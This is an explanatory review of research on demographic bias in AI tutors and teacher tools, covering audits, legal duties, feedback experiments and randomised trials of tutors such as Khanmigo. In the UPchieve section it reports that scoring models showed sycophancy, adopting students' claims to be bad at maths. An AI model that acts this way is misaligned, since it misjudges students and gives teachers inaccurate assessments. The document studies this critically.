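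The differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.88 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.55 for Claude 3 Opus). But 66 sessions spread over several groups are too few to rule out bias, and the analysis seems to have used even fewer. The published statistic for GPT-4 Turbo, F(4, 41), implies five groups and 46 sessions, or about nine per group. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 100 points, a test comparing two groups of nine students would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if one group's scores were about 130 points too low relative to the other's. Detecting a 20-point gap that reliably would take nearly 400 students per group.

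The average was roughly 7% lower for Hispanic and Latine students than for White students, 15% lower for students who were both Black and Hispanic or Latine, and lowest for Asian students. These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers added a constant to every error to make it positive. If they calculated the percentages after adding it, each percentage depends on the constant's size. UPchieve calls the results "indicative and inspirational rather than definitive."

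A matched-pair test would have needed far fewer sessions. UPchieve planned one that used models to rewrite the same transcripts in AAVE and Mexican Spanglish, but dropped it because the models produced conventional Spanish and outdated, stereotyped AAVE.

### Problems that an average does not reveal

UPchieve read the models' explanations of their scores and found that the models tended to accept students' claims to be bad at maths, whether or not the claims were true. This is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to adopt the user's opinion. It could penalise students who are modest about their ability, which UPchieve suggests as a possible reason for the low estimates for Asian students, though the study did not test this. A developer could do so by adding "I'm so bad at maths" to one copy of each transcript and comparing the scores, then checking which students actually write such things.

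The models were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and even the same prompt could give different scores for the same session. Detailed instructions on how to assess a conversation often worked worse than vague ones, and the examples in a prompt changed which concepts the models looked for. Even when told to judge only maths, the models commented on "professionalism" and "engagement", which students from different cultures may show in different ways.

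The models also bunched scores around the average and were generally too positive. This made it hard to identify students who needed extra help or harder work, according to UPchieve's head of product, Chris Shaw, in *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity*, published by the US education non-profit Digital Promise. Bunched scores also shrink the gaps between groups, so a small gap does not necessarily show that a model treats groups equally.

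UPchieve then launched the feature, called Progress Reports, with several safeguards, including rubrics, smaller and more objective questions, a second model to check for bias, and an instruction to avoid bias. The published study does not compare bias before and after these changes, so it cannot show which of them helped. UPchieve planned to collect more test scores from students who used the feature, which would allow a larger study.

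### One tutor with different models inside

A tutoring company can usually build its product on any of several general-purpose models, called foundation models. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) examined how that choice affects LiveHint AI, Carnegie Learning's maths tutor.

Carnegie Learning describes a test of LiveHint AI in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The researchers wrote a baseline message from a simulated student, then varied it. Some versions stated an identity, such as "I am Spanish". Others gave an indirect sign, such as Indian English in place of American English, or contained typos and slang. The researchers then compared LiveHint AI's responses when it ran on different foundation models. Because this design keeps the rest of the product in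 place, it tests something closer to what students would use than testing a model alone would.

The models behaved differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to switch languages, for instance to Spanish when a message mentioned being Spanish. It was also more likely to simplify its language and add explanations when a message contained typos or slang. Carnegie Learning's account does not give the frequency of these changes.

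Whether these responses are biased depends on the student. A student who writes in English and gets an answer in Spanish has been misjudged if she doesn't want it, but another student might be grateful. Carnegie Learning suggests letting students choose the language. Simpler explanations are harder to judge, because a typo is weak evidence that a student needs help with maths. The baseline message mentioned no nationality, so a comparison with "I am American" would have been more informative.

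LiveHint AI can use a different model for each part of the system, so the company could replace only the part that causes a problem and then retest.

### A disputed test of behaviour plans

Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, published an assessment in August of AI teacher assistants from Google, Khan Academy, Curipod and MagicSchool. These tools write material for teachers rather than students, but they are relevant here because they often use the same kinds of model as AI tutors, and because teachers may act on what they produce.

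Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes the test that attracted the most attention. Researchers tested MagicSchool's behaviour-suggestion tool and a similar Google Classroom shortcut to Gemini, Google's model. They described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, entering the same description 50 times with names common among White people and 50 times with names common among Black people. Half the names in each set were female.

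The plans for students with Black-associated names were more punitive overall. For Annie, Gemini advised "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it advised "immediate" responses and reinforcement only for desired behaviour. For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, with no mention of positive reinforcement. Most of these plans would look reasonable to a teacher who saw only one. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argued in Education Week (2025) that such subtle differences are potentially more worrying than obvious stereotypes because they are harder to catch.

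Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate the findings, but Google turned off the shortcut for further testing after Chalkbeat asked about it. MagicSchool said it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names. It also began working with Common Sense Media on detecting bias. MagicSchool's website had promoted the assistant as "an unbiased tool" for some discipline decisions.

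A failed replication is hard to weigh without knowing how many plans the companies generated and how they compared them. If a tool recommended positive reinforcement in 60% of plans for one set of names and 40% for the other, a second test with 50 plans per group would find a significant difference only about half the time. The companies may also have used a newer version of the model or a different description of the student. But a few examples, such as Annie and Lakeesha, do not establish a pattern either. Publishing all the plans and a scoring rule fixed in advance, then having people apply the rule without seeing the names, would settle the dispute.

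Google also said it had invested in "diverse and representative training data" to minimise bias, but it offered no figures linking that data to the behaviour plans. Schools already suspend Black students more often and discipline them more harshly for subjective offences such as disruption. The plans may therefore reflect historical bias, which representative data would reproduce.

*AI Teacher Assistants*, from the non-profit Common Sense Media, tells teachers to avoid using AI for behaviour plans, progress reports and Individualized Education Programs (IEPs), the formal plans for US students with disabilities. This is stricter than a warning to check for bias. The stated reason is that these documents require information from many sources over a long time, which a short prompt does not contain.

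Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Gemini K–12, Google's newer product for schools, would still draft IEPs and notices removing a student from school. The review rated fairness a moderate risk. Gemini K–12 handled obvious stereotypes well, but it wrote lessons on California's missions from the Spanish colonisers' perspective and tended to set maths problems about Africa in rural areas. These are examples, and the review did not measure how common they are.

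The same review criticised Gemini K–12 for treating students too similarly. The product gave a sixth grader and a high school senior the same responses, written at about an eleventh-grade reading level. A matched-pair test by age would have found no difference, even though the younger student received an explanation she couldn't follow.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

Model developers have large numbers of real conversations, which outside auditors lack. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) used such conversations to test six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. They took the first message of each conversation and generated new responses as if the user had different names. The messages covered 66 common tasks in nine domains, including education.

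GPT-4o served as the judge. It read two responses to the same message, without knowing which name had produced which, and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The score for a message is

score = Pr(pair fits the stereotype) − Pr(pair fits its reverse).

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The model suggested engineering projects 95% of the time for Anthony and about half the time for Ashley. If the judge considers every mismatch stereotypical, the score is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both names had led to engineering half the time, each product would be 0.25 and the score would be zero, even though many individual pairs would look biased.

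OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that users' names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and up to about 1% in some domains with older models. Requests to write a story had the highest rates. The paper found no significant difference in response quality, including accuracy and clarity. It also reports that reinforcement learning after pretraining greatly reduced the stereotypes.

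The researchers asked a varied group of people to rate some of the same pairs. The judge's ratings matched theirs less closely for race than for gender, so the results for race are less certain.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

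When comparing Hispanic and White names, the judge and the human raters agreed on the direction of the stereotype less than half the time. A low measured rate of stereotypes in that comparison is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

The measure could also miss differences that matter in a tutor, such as slightly softer criticism of an essay, because the judge was told to ignore minor ones. A separate analysis of GPT-4o mini used the judge to look for any consistent difference, harmful or not. The judge rated the response to the female name as the simpler explanation in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap is small, and human raters agreed only weakly with the judge about features such as simple language.

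The test changes only the user's name and examines only the response to a first message. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups also write differently and ask about different things, which changing a name cannot capture. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of conversations at the time, but a tutor that students log into through school may always have it. A tutoring company therefore cannot rely on a low score for ChatGPT to predict how its own product will behave.

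OpenAI said in 2024 that it had made the name test part of its standard evaluations and would use the results when deciding whether to release models. It also pointed to fairness results in the system cards for GPT-4o and o1, which are documents describing each model's tests and risks. One result compared how accurately a model recognised the speech of different groups, which is relevant to a reading tutor. A tutoring company would need results like these for the current model, and for students rather than users in general.

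### What providers check and what teachers notice

Interviews give some idea of what happens at companies that publish nothing. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators and people at six educational technology providers between November 2023 and February 2024. Each provider's product had at least 10,000 active student users.

All six providers were trying to prevent toxic or biased content, but they were less sure how to address bias than toxicity. Most used existing software that detects insults, threats, profanity and sexual content. Such software would not flag a polite response that reflects lower expectations of one student than of another. Two providers instructed their models to avoid biased responses, but such instructions have had little effect in some experiments.

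Only one company described collecting data from students to check whether its tool was equally helpful across demographic groups. Others limited their access to student data because they did not want to seem "creepy". Companies that do this cannot compare real results by group, but they can still run matched-pair tests with invented students.

Testing was harder for providers that relied on another company's model. One had to keep retesting its prompts and safeguards in case a change to the model had altered the responses. Two said fine-tuning was impractical because they would have to repeat it after each update. For such companies, collecting more varied training data would not be a realistic remedy, even if it did reduce unequal results.

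The researchers began by asking 23 educators an open question about their worries, and the eighteenth person interviewed was the first to mention toxic or biased content. When asked about it directly, eight of the 23 showed a higher level of concern. Some had seen "Eurocentric" material or negative stereotypes about Black children. Several felt able to handle such content by discussing it with their class, but they worried more about students using a model without a teacher there to step in.

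Their confidence is reasonable for a stereotype visible in the text, but teachers cannot find unequal responses by reading ordinary chat logs. They would have to compare matched responses.

The sample was small, and most participants already viewed LLMs positively. Practices may also have changed since early 2024. But demand for better tests has continued. Digital Promise's *Blueprints for Better AI in Education* (2026) reports that people consulted about shared resources for schools asked for audits of whether models perform equally well across student groups.

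### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most specific duties on training data. It classes several educational uses as high-risk, including systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results only steer a student's further learning. This probably covers a tutor that assesses students and uses the results to choose their next lesson, but it may not cover a chatbot that only explains topics on request. The Act exempts some systems in its high-risk categories that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, so a tutor that builds a detailed learner profile would be hard to exempt.

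For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as ethnic origin to do this.

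The duty to look for biases matters because representative data can still contain historical bias. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or require a matched-pair test. It is also hard to apply when a company builds on someone else's model. Carnegie Learning says it generally does not know what data its foundation models learned from, but a company that sells a high-risk tutor under its own name is normally the provider responsible for it.

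The Act as adopted set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for educational systems. A company should check the amended text for the date that applies to its product.

Great Britain has no comparable statute on AI, but the Equality Act 2010 applies regardless of what software a school uses. It prohibits schools from discriminating against pupils in how they provide education, and requires state schools to have due regard to equality when they make decisions. In the United States, federal civil-rights laws prohibit discrimination by race, sex and disability in schools that receive federal money. None of these laws specifies a bias test that an AI tutor must pass before release.

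Colorado went further in a 2024 law that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including decisions about educational opportunities. An algebra hint is probably not such a decision, but a recommendation to place a student in a lower maths class might be. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its content, so the original wording may no longer describe what developers and users must do.

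### Guidance and voluntary standards

England's Department for Education has published product safety standards for generative AI in schools. They call for testing with a varied and realistic range of users, and for further testing before a new version or model is released. The standards are guidance and create no legal duty of their own, but schools can use them to decide which products to buy.

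American guidance is less specific about bias. In 2025 Chalkbeat reported that recent federal guidelines on AI in schools did not directly address it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, has published advice on managing bias in AI, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the advice lists several measures of fairness without specific guidelines for using them. A developer who follows it may still have to decide alone how many students to test and how large a gap to accept.

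*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) supports leaving those numbers open because developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every use. It avoids prescribing fixed outcomes, such as a rule that one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's. Instead, it calls for developers to disclose how they built a system and to evaluate it under different designs and inputs. The comparison of models inside LiveHint AI is one such evaluation.

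The argument is weaker for a finished tutor, because the company knows its purpose and users. Schools could ask the company before buying for the largest gap it accepts, the number of matched pairs, the model version and the results for each group.

Voluntary certification is one way to check such information. In April 2025, Digital Promise introduced a certificate called Responsibly Designed AI, which covers privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and users' control over the product. LiveHint AI was among the first products to earn it.

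## Experiments on how biased or adapted responses affect students

Audits and certificates examine what a tutor writes. Schools care about their results because they assume that students who get worse responses learn less. Zhao and colleagues chose teaching measures they consider most important for learning, but the student in their test was a language model. To check the assumption, researchers have to give people different responses, preferably at random, and measure what those people write, say or score.

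An audit can measure how much a tutor's feedback differs between groups of students, but only an experiment with students can show how much that difference affects their work. Suppose a tutor makes an average of 4.0 useful criticisms on essays by one group and 3.6 on essays by another. If an experiment finds that students act on a quarter of the comments they get, the second group fixes an average of 0.1 fewer problems per essay. That may be trivial for one assignment but serious over several years, especially if the missing comments were the important ones.

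### Does praise help students accept criticism?

Tan and colleagues found that LLMs gave more praise and less criticism to students described as Black. The most relevant experiments with people predate LLMs and examined how a human teacher can criticise a student's work when the student may suspect the teacher of prejudice.

In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) had Black and White undergraduates write an essay and gave them detailed, mostly negative comments from a White reviewer. One group received only the criticism. A second group also received general praise, and a third also read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. Psychologists call this third version "wise feedback".

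Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*. Wise feedback made Black students less likely to suspect the reviewer of bias and increased their reported motivation. Adding praise to criticism did not improve their response. The type of feedback made no difference to White students. In two further experiments, neither high standards nor the assurance was enough on its own to help Black students.

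This is good reason to doubt that praise makes criticism easier to accept, but weak evidence that too much praise does harm. Adding praise did no better than criticism alone, but that doesn't show it did worse. Every student also received the full criticism, whereas the LLMs tended to replace some of it with praise. And the students reported how motivated they felt, which may not predict whether they would rewrite an essay.

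Yeager and colleagues argue that over-praise may speed up students' withdrawal from school. They cite experiments in which positive feedback from White evaluators lowered minority students' self-esteem in some circumstances. Lower self-esteem could plausibly reduce effort, but those experiments don't show that it does. Students also may not read the same motives into praise from software as into praise from a person.

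### A one-sentence note on an essay

Yeager and colleagues used the method in real classrooms and measured what students did. In their first experiment, 44 seventh-graders at a suburban US school, half Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, who were all White, commented on the drafts as usual and corrected an average of eight spelling, punctuation and grammar errors per essay.

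The researchers then attached, at random, one of two notes that the teacher had handwritten in advance. One gave "very high expectations" as the reason for the comments and added, "I know that you can reach them." The other said the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper." The teachers did not know which students got which note. Students had about a week to hand in an optional revision. The published percentages imply 11 students in each cell of this table.

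| Students | Revised after neutral note | Revised after high-standards note |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 of 11 (27%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| White | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The difference among Black students is large, but it depends on four students. Yeager and colleagues report it as significant (p = 0.045) after adjusting for gender, first-draft score and teacher. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.20 for the unadjusted counts. Adjustment is legitimate and can make an experiment more precise, but a result that is significant only after adjustment in a sample this small needs repeating.

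Whether the note helped Black students more than White students is even less certain. The increase was 36 percentage points for Black students and 18 for White students, but the margin of error on the difference between those increases is over 50 points. The researchers' test of this difference gave p = 0.87. They emphasise that the effect was significant only among Black students, but this doesn't show that the effect differed reliably between the two groups.

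An exploratory analysis suggested that the high-standards note mattered most for Black students who had long distrusted their school. The model estimated that 82% of them would revise with that note and none with the neutral one, while Black students with high trust would revise at the same rate either way. The researchers call this result tentative because the sample was small.

Handing in a revision also doesn't show that a student has learned to write better. The second experiment measured this more directly by scoring the final drafts, which were better after the high-standards note. In the third, researchers taught students at a low-income high school to see criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them. Black students' grades rose, but the experiment changed how students interpreted feedback without changing the feedback itself. It is therefore better evidence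 that trust affects achievement than that rewording comments does.

### What follows for withheld criticism

None of the three experiments withheld criticism from anyone, but they show that the same criticism can be more or less useful depending on what the student thinks it means. If only 27% of Black students revised after ordinary criticism with a neutral note, leaving out some of that criticism might have made little difference to the other 73%. Leaving it out would have done more harm to students who trusted the teacher enough to use it, so the harm from withheld criticism probably depends on how likely a student is to act on it.

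Still, students can't correct mistakes that nobody points out. In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) call softened or withheld criticism "a huge disservice to students" for this reason. The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the missing comment was correct, the student would have understood it, and somebody else would have pointed out the problem.

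The experiments give some reasons for caution about having an AI tutor add the high-standards sentence to every response. Yeager and colleagues included only students with average grades of B or C, because they expected failing students to find the note insincere and top students to find it out of place. Each student also got the note once, in the handwriting of a teacher who knew them. Students could easily start to skip the same sentence if it appeared under every algebra hint, from software that has no expectations of anyone. It might work better if the tutor pointed to something the student had already done well enough to justify the confidence, and a company could test this.

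### Later studies of the same method

A 2017 follow-up reported effects that lasted for years. According to the Society for Research in Child Development, the researchers randomly assigned 88 Black and White seventh-graders in social studies classes to receive wise feedback or not. UT Austin reports that Black students who received it had fewer discipline incidents the next year and a higher rate of college enrolment more than five years later.

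These would be remarkable effects for one short note. Yeager and Purdie-Vaughns worked on both publications, and the students' grade, subject and racial groups match, so the follow-up's 88 students may include some from the 2014 experiments. The follow-up is an independent replication only if the samples were separate. It is also small: if half the students were Black, each condition had about 22 Black students, and the margin of error on a difference in college enrolment would be around 30 percentage points.

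*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* describes an experiment with 94 undergraduates as the first conceptual replication of the 2014 work, a test of the same idea in a new setting. The paper concludes that strong relationships are central to how students use feedback. An AI tutor may be at a disadvantage because students have less reason to care about its assessment of them.

Kalkstein and colleagues describe the earlier field experiments as small-scale and have developed a course that teaches the method to teachers. Their largest pilot began with 36 teachers and measured how confident they felt and how well they understood the idea. It had no comparison group and did not measure students' learning, so it adds little to the evidence on how feedback affects students.

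### A science lesson in two dialects

Dialect is the only area where a classroom experiment found a very large effect from changing how educational software speaks. Finkelstein (2015), in *Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems*, summarises a 2013 experiment in which third-graders who spoke AAVE heard the same example of scientific reasoning in either AAVE or standard English. Children who heard it in AAVE improved their own reasoning by an average of two standard deviations.

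A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes what appears to be the same study. The children saw a picture of a character called Jamie and heard recordings of a child's voice. They recorded a greeting and a science explanation for Jamie, listened to Jamie's explanation, then recorded another of their own. Jamie spoke only AAVE, only standard English, or AAVE when socialising and standard English for science.

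Justine Cassell, whose team ran the study, told The Hechinger Report that the researchers looked for hypotheses and supporting evidence. The children did best when Jamie used AAVE throughout.

Two standard deviations is an unusually large effect for a short recording. Finkelstein's summary gives neither the number of children nor a margin of error, so the estimate could be very imprecise. With ten children in each of two groups, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 3.1 standard deviations.

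The children made their second recordings soon after Jamie's example, so they may partly have been imitating it. A test on a different science problem some weeks later would be better evidence of learning. The acoustic results also show that children in the standard-English condition spoke more slowly and with more effort, as if they felt they had to match Jamie's dialect. They may have understood the science as well as the other children did but had more trouble expressing it. That would still be a problem in a classroom, but the remedy might be to let children answer however they like rather than to change the dialect of the lesson.

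Cassell, in *Scaffolding Science Achievement in a Culturally Diverse Classroom*, offers two explanations for the benefit. Children may process information more easily in their own dialect, or they may feel more rapport with a character who talks like them. The version of Jamie that switched dialects helps a little to decide between them. It greeted the children in AAVE, so if a friendly greeting were enough, they should have done about as well as those who heard AAVE throughout. But the result doesn't settle the question, because a character who keeps to the dialect may also build more rapport.

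For bias testing, the experiment mainly illustrates that identical responses can lead to unequal performance. A tutor that explains science to everyone in standard English would pass a matched-pair test while disadvantaging some children. That doesn't mean a tutor should guess a child's race and switch to AAVE, because the researchers chose children who spoke the dialect and used recordings of a child. Teachers told Finkelstein's team that they would be very uncomfortable using such a system, whatever the benefits, and Cassell said that some schools had refused her access.

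The effect of LLM-generated dialect may depend on whether it is typed or spoken. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that used African American English and had speakers of the dialect compare them with standard-English chatbots. The typed versions often did worse than standard English, while spoken versions benefited from an African American voice and dialect. Dialect from an LLM may seem like a caricature when typed but not when spoken in a natural voice.

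Finch and colleagues studied how well the chatbots performed rather than what people learned from them, and the two can differ. Cassell recalled an older study in which students preferred an on-screen maths tutor of their own gender and ethnicity but learned most from the White male one. She was not surprised by the result, because the Black male character wore gold chains and a backwards cap. A company that asks students which tutor they like best could therefore choose one that teaches them less.

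### Writing with suggestions from an LLM

A biased tutor could also affect the content of students' work, for instance by suggesting stereotypes that they repeat. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) looked for this in 231 people who reviewed business plans in German. Fifty-two were university students in a class who got general writing advice from an older kind of program. The other 179 were recruited online and all reviewed the same plan for a ski-instruction business, either without help or with suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing a key.

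For each word w in a review, the researchers calculated

bias(w) = log[P(w | male words) / P(w | female words)],

which is positive if the word appears near words such as "he" more often than near words such as "she". The table shows the averages for the people recruited online.

| Writing help | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.065 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.099 | 0.486 |
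| GPT-3 | 44 | 0.115 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | −0.058 | 0.592 |

None of the differences was significant, and Wambsganss and colleagues conclude that bias in the models did not transfer to people's writing. But the experiment could not really test whether bias transfers, because the suggestions showed no significant bias. GPT-2's internal numbers strongly linked male names with careers, but that link did not appear in its suggestions. The study is therefore evidence that a bias inside a model may never reach the user, but how people respond to biased suggestions remains unknown.

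The groups were also fairly small. If the standard deviations describe variation between reviews, the 95% interval for the difference between the GPT-3 group and the group without help runs from about −0.18 to 0.28. Stereotypes can also cancel out in the average score. If "career" scores +0.5 in a review because it appears near male words, and "family" scores −0.5 because it appears near female words, their average is zero, the same as in a review with no stereotypes.

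Wambsganss and colleagues point out that a review of a ski business leaves little room for gender bias. An essay about choosing a career would leave more. In a stronger experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to receive neutral or deliberately stereotyped suggestions on such a topic, then count the stereotypes in the sentences people wrote themselves. The researchers would need to count accepted suggestions separately, because people can copy a sentence without adopting its view.

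### Simpler text and the experiment still needed

None of these experiments varied reading level, so they can't show whether the simpler explanations that LLMs gave to students described as poor or disabled would hurt those students' learning. If children in the dialect experiment reasoned better because the language was easier for them to process, plainer wording might help some students too. Any harm is more likely to come from leaving out content, such as the last steps of a solution, when simplifying the wording.

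An experiment on AI feedback could separate the effects of praise and criticism, which usually change together in a biased tutor. Students would write a draft and receive one of four sets of LLM comments, with or without extra praise and with full or reduced criticism. Teachers who didn't know which comments a student had received would score the revision and a new essay written some weeks later without the tutor, since a student can follow a comment without learning from it. Another experiment could separate the effects of wording and mathematical content in the same way.

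The sample would have to be far larger than 44. Suppose about half of students produce a satisfactory new essay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of reduced criticism, the researchers would need about

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 393 students

with full criticism and as many with reduced criticism, or roughly 785 in total. To detect that the effect is ten points larger for one of two equally large groups of students, they would need about four times as many, or 3,140.

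Deliberately giving some students worse feedback raises an ethical problem. Wambsganss and colleagues recruited people online for the LLM conditions to avoid the risk of harming students in a real class. In a school, researchers could limit the harm by using an ungraded assignment and giving everyone the full comments as soon as they collected the second essay.

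## Randomised trials of AI tutors: results for different groups

Trials of access avoid this ethical problem because researchers don't deliberately give anyone worse feedback. They give randomly chosen students or classes an AI tutor and compare their later grades or test scores with those of students who have no tutor. Several of these trials have included thousands of students, and some report results separately for different groups.

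However, the results of these trials depend on much more than the quality of a tutor's responses. The trials usually compare everyone who had access to the tutor with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. One group may gain less than another because it used the tutor less, knew less at the start or got worse responses.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant built on GPT-4o in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, 2026). The assistant answered students' questions using course materials their instructors had selected. The researchers grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add the assistant to their course sites. The courses had 2,379 undergraduates.

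Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. A drop of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students (the first in their families to go to university) as for other students. There was little evidence that the effects differed between other groups. Hispanic students were more likely than White students to use the assistant, and students with the lowest high-school grades generally used it more than those with higher grades.

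### Few students used the assistant

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that the trial does not support its main claims. He points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them.

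This objection is serious. If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations across all students would mean a drop of about 1.9 standard deviations per user (0.29/0.15), enough to take an average student to the 3rd percentile. Participation would have to fall by about six standard deviations per user, which is not believable.

So if the effect is real, most of it must have had another cause. The instructors may have answered fewer questions or changed their assignments because students had the assistant. An official AI tool on the course site may also have encouraged students to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Liu and colleagues say the results must be understood in the context of AI use in the university and in wider society.

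Chance is another possible explanation. Random assignment makes large groups similar, but each group had only about 15 instructors. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many online quizzes they set, so a few unusual instructors could noticeably change both results.

This last problem is less likely to affect the result for first-generation students. A strict instructor lowers the grades of everyone in the class, so strictness alone should not create a gap between classmates. But it could if it mainly affected weaker students, or if first-generation students were concentrated in certain courses. The gap appeared in the full sample and among sections of the same course, but the second sample is part of the first, so it does not independently confirm the result.

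The researchers also compared several groups, so the first-generation result could be due to chance. It is still a good reason to analyse first-generation students separately in the next trial. But it is weak evidence that the assistant's responses were biased, because most students with access never received one.

### Why results for groups are uncertain

Suppose a trial has N students, half of whom get a tutor at random, and their scores have a variance of σ². The uncertainty in the tutor's overall effect, measured as a variance, is 4σ²/N. Now divide the students into two groups of equal size and estimate the effect in each. Each estimate uses half as many students, so its variance doubles to 8σ²/N. The variances add when the researchers subtract one estimate from the other:

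8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N.

Detecting a difference between groups takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because the estimate of the difference has four times the variance. A trial needs about 500 students for an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.25 standard deviations. It needs about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting that one group gained 0.25 standard deviations more than the other, and about 8,000 if the difference is half as large.

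Trials need even more students when one group is small. If a group makes up 10% of the students, detecting a difference of 0.25 takes about 5,600 students rather than 2,000. Trials therefore usually find no significant difference between groups, even when one exists.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The most detailed results by group come from a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during the school's existing daily sessions for students behind in maths. The other grades continued with their usual teaching, which often included practice software without conversational AI.

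Maths scores rose by 0.04 standard deviations per term. The next table shows how much more or less each group gained than students outside it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Difference in gain (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | +0.021 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Black students | −0.008 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Hispanic students | −0.004 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
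| Students eligible for free or cheaper meals | +0.005 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Students in special education | +0.002 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

None of the differences is significant. Oreopoulos and Low say their design can rule out only differences larger than about 0.05, which is more than the average effect. Students who were not Black gained 0.043, and the range for Black students includes differences that would cancel this gain completely or nearly double it. The trial is good evidence against a large gap, but it doesn't show that the groups gained equally.

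These estimates are more precise than the rule of four predicts. The standard error for the overall effect was 0.019, so the rule predicts about 0.038 for the difference between girls and boys, but the published standard error for that difference is 0.021. The rule assumes that each student is randomised separately, whereas this trial randomised whole grades. A good teacher or a cancelled session affects girls and boys in the same grade alike, so much of that variation drops out of the comparison between them.

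The trial provides even less evidence about whether Khanmigo's responses were equally good for every group, because students seldom asked for them. In the second-year usage records, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers, clicks on suggested prompts or requests for the solution. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI.

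Suppose that Khanmigo's responses nevertheless produced a quarter of the gain, or 0.01 standard deviations, and that biased responses halved this benefit for one group. The gap between groups would be 0.005 standard deviations. With a standard error of 0.021, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.06 or larger, and detecting a gap of 0.005 would take roughly 140 times as many students. A matched-pair test could find the same bias with far less effort.

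### Trials that separate the AI from the practice

In a second trial in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) randomly gave more than 6,000 middle school students either the full version of a maths program called NUMI or a version without its AI tutor. Both versions had videos, practice problems and worked solutions. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on.

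Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly but, after a mistake, were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among students who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question about the first topic they had practised. The result was only marginally significant. Because the two versions were otherwise alike, this trial gives better evidence about the AI itself than the Khanmigo trial does. The benefit is small, and any difference in benefit between groups would probably be smaller still.

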